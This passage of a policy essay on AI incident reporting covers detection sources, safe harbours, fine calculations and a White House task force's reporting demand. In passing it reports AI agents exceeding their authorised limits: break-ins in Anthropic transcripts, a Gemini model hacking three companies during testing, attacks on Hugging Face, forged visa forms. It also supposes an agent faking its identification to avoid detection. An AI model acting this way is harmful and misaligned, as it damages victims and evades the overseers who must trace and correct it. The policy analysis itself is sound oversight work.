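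Investigators in different states and countries also need to compare cases. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use, so a warning relevant to national security could stay in a state office in Illinois. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign an agreement to protect it, and the United States could sign one.

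### Finding out without the developer's help

Even a well-drafted duty will fail if only the developer knows about the incidents. CSET proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. It found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting had left incidents unreported and produced data that researchers could not compare.

Aviation shows how collecting reports from several sources can help. Airlines and others report an estimated 91% of collisions between US commercial aircraft and wildlife, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic service employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Few people have a reason to hide a wildlife collision, though, so AI developers would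 probably report a much smaller share of their incidents.

Victims are the most obvious alternative source, but they may not know that an AI agent was responsible or who was running it. Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers but could not tell who was behind it. The Philadelphia police could not easily have known that an AI model had written the tip, and the State Department would be unlikely to notice a few incomplete forms among its millions of visa applications. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions. If a victim could trace an agent to the company running it, the company would find it much harder to keep an incident quiet. An agent trying to avoid detection might remove or fake its identification, so network providers would probably have to help.

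Outside evaluators see many incidents first. The UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its own tests of an Anthropic model, and an outside lab was testing Gemini when the model hacked three companies. A law could require evaluators to notify the regulator directly. Developers might then give them less access, so the law would also have to guarantee access.

Employees are better placed than any outsider to notice when a company fails to report an incident. California protects those who report a catastrophic danger, but a worker who thinks the company has wrongly classified a smaller incident may not be protected. Legislators could extend the protection to anyone who reasonably believes that the company has broken its reporting duty, wherever they work.

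Auditors who spot-check a company's records are unlikely to catch incidents it failed to report, because serious incidents are so rare. If an auditor had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts at random, and each of the three break-ins appeared in a single transcript, the auditor would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Auditors would need to run their own searches over all the records, or plant fake incidents to test whether the company's monitoring detects them.

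Letters from politicians are a poor substitute for these powers. After the July disclosures, Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, and whether it had told anyone. Casar later complained that the company's reply did not address the question. A regulator that can fine a company for an incomplete answer has a better chance of getting the information it asks for.

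Some incidents involve no frontier developer. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to University of Toronto research that showed how publicly available models running on ordinary devices could power a computer worm. They call for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents. A legal duty to report for everyone who runs an agent would have the same weakness as a witness law, because it would bind huge numbers of people who had never heard of it. An easy voluntary channel makes more sense for people who run agents.

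### What a safe harbour should protect

A candid report explains what failed and when the company's engineers knew about it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same facts to prove a case. GovAI therefore suggests trying out safe harbours that encourage early, honest reports.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a law could protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit in advance and get it back gradually if they report in good faith. The authorities would then not have to collect a fine, but they would still have to find out whether a company was hiding something.

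Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both produce safety lessons and hold companies to account, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. American aviation has a separate system for mistakes, which lets pilots report their own errors to NASA. The aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty if the error was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

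A similar rule for AI developers could waive fines for the safety failure that a company reports and stop the government from using the report as evidence. It should not protect the logs and messages, because they existed before the report. It should also leave victims free to sue, because otherwise a company like Hugging Face might have to pay for damage done by someone else's agents. Allowing these lawsuits limits how much protection a safe harbour can offer, since they may be what developers fear most.

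Companies could abuse even this limited protection. One might describe a serious break-in as minor, or send hundreds of vague reports so that it could claim to have disclosed whatever came out later. Another might report an incident only after a journalist called. The protection should therefore cover only the facts in the report, and a company should lose it if it leaves out something important that it knew. Reports made after a regulator, victim or journalist has asked about the incident should not be protected.

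In a related request, the Frontier Model Forum asks legislators to ensure that companies don't trigger a reporting duty by sharing information with one another, because they would otherwise share less. If this exemption were too broad, six competitors could discuss a serious incident that the regulator had never heard of. The law could protect what companies tell each other but still require the company that had the incident to report it.

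### Fines that outweigh the cost of honesty

The developer in the earlier example expected an honest report to cost it $5 million. Suppose its yearly revenue is $10 billion. The table shows its expected penalty for silence at two probabilities of detection. Detection here means that the regulator both finds the incident and proves the company should have reported it.

| Chance of detection | $1 million fine (SB 53's maximum) | $300 million fine (3% of revenue) | $30 million fine (a tenth of that) |
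|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $6 million | $600,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $60 million | $6 million |

If the company cares only about money, it will report when the expected penalty is above $5 million. SB 53's maximum fine would never be enough, even if detection were certain. A fine of 3% of revenue would be enough at either chance of detection, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. The last column is more realistic, and there the company stays silent at 2% and reports at 20%. The chance at which it changes its mind is the cost of reporting divided by the fine:

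$5 million / $30 million ≈ 17%

A regulator could get the same deterrent effect by making the fine ten times larger or detection ten times more likely. Better detection is more useful because it also uncovers the incidents that companies still hide.

A safe harbour instead lowers the cost of an honest report. If it cut that cost to $500,000, even a 2% chance of a $30 million fine would be enough to make reporting the cheaper option. But where most of the cost comes from victims' claims, as in this example, a safe harbour would have to block those claims to lower it that much.

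Companies that miss the deadline also need a reason to come forward, as Volokh argued about witnesses. Let *c* be the cost of reporting, *G* the fine for reporting late, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the fine for staying silent. Coming forward late is cheaper when

*c* + *G* < *p* × *F*

If a company that stays silent has a 20% chance of a $30 million fine, and reporting costs $5 million, *G* has to be below $1 million. At the daily rate in the federal crash order, the fine for a late report would exceed that amount after 36 days. A law with daily fines should therefore cap them for companies that come forward on their own.

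Fines on a company may matter little to the manager who decides whether to report. Legislators could require a senior executive to certify each year that the company has monitored its models properly and reported every listed event. Having to certify the monitoring would give executives a personal reason to ask what their staff had found, whereas certifying only the reports would reward them for knowing as little as possible.

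### The White House's demand

The visa applications led the US government to demand such reports. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. The statement cited no law, only an agreement with the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed that agreement in September, and President Trump has called it "morally binding", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

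On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days (until mid-February 2027) to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. Stan writes, citing Bloomberg, that the members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. The next day, NIST and the two security agencies published their guidance on control incidents. The guidance includes channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the agencies, but companies don't have to use these channels.

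The task force may since have become more lenient. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, reports that in mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Michael was still working with developers on a standard way to report. If the article is right, the government is offering a safe harbour before it has created a duty to report. That reduces the legal risk of reporting but leaves the expected penalty for silence at zero, so a company that cared only about money would still keep quiet about anything embarrassing. Advice to federal agencies also can't stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing.

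California could make some of the federal work legally binding. SB 53 lets the state accept federal rules, or even guidance, in place of its own rules if they are at least about as strict. A developer that chooses the federal version and then fails to comply breaks California's law. The federal definition of a control incident covers much more than California's, so few developers would choose the federal version unless the federal government offered them protection in return.
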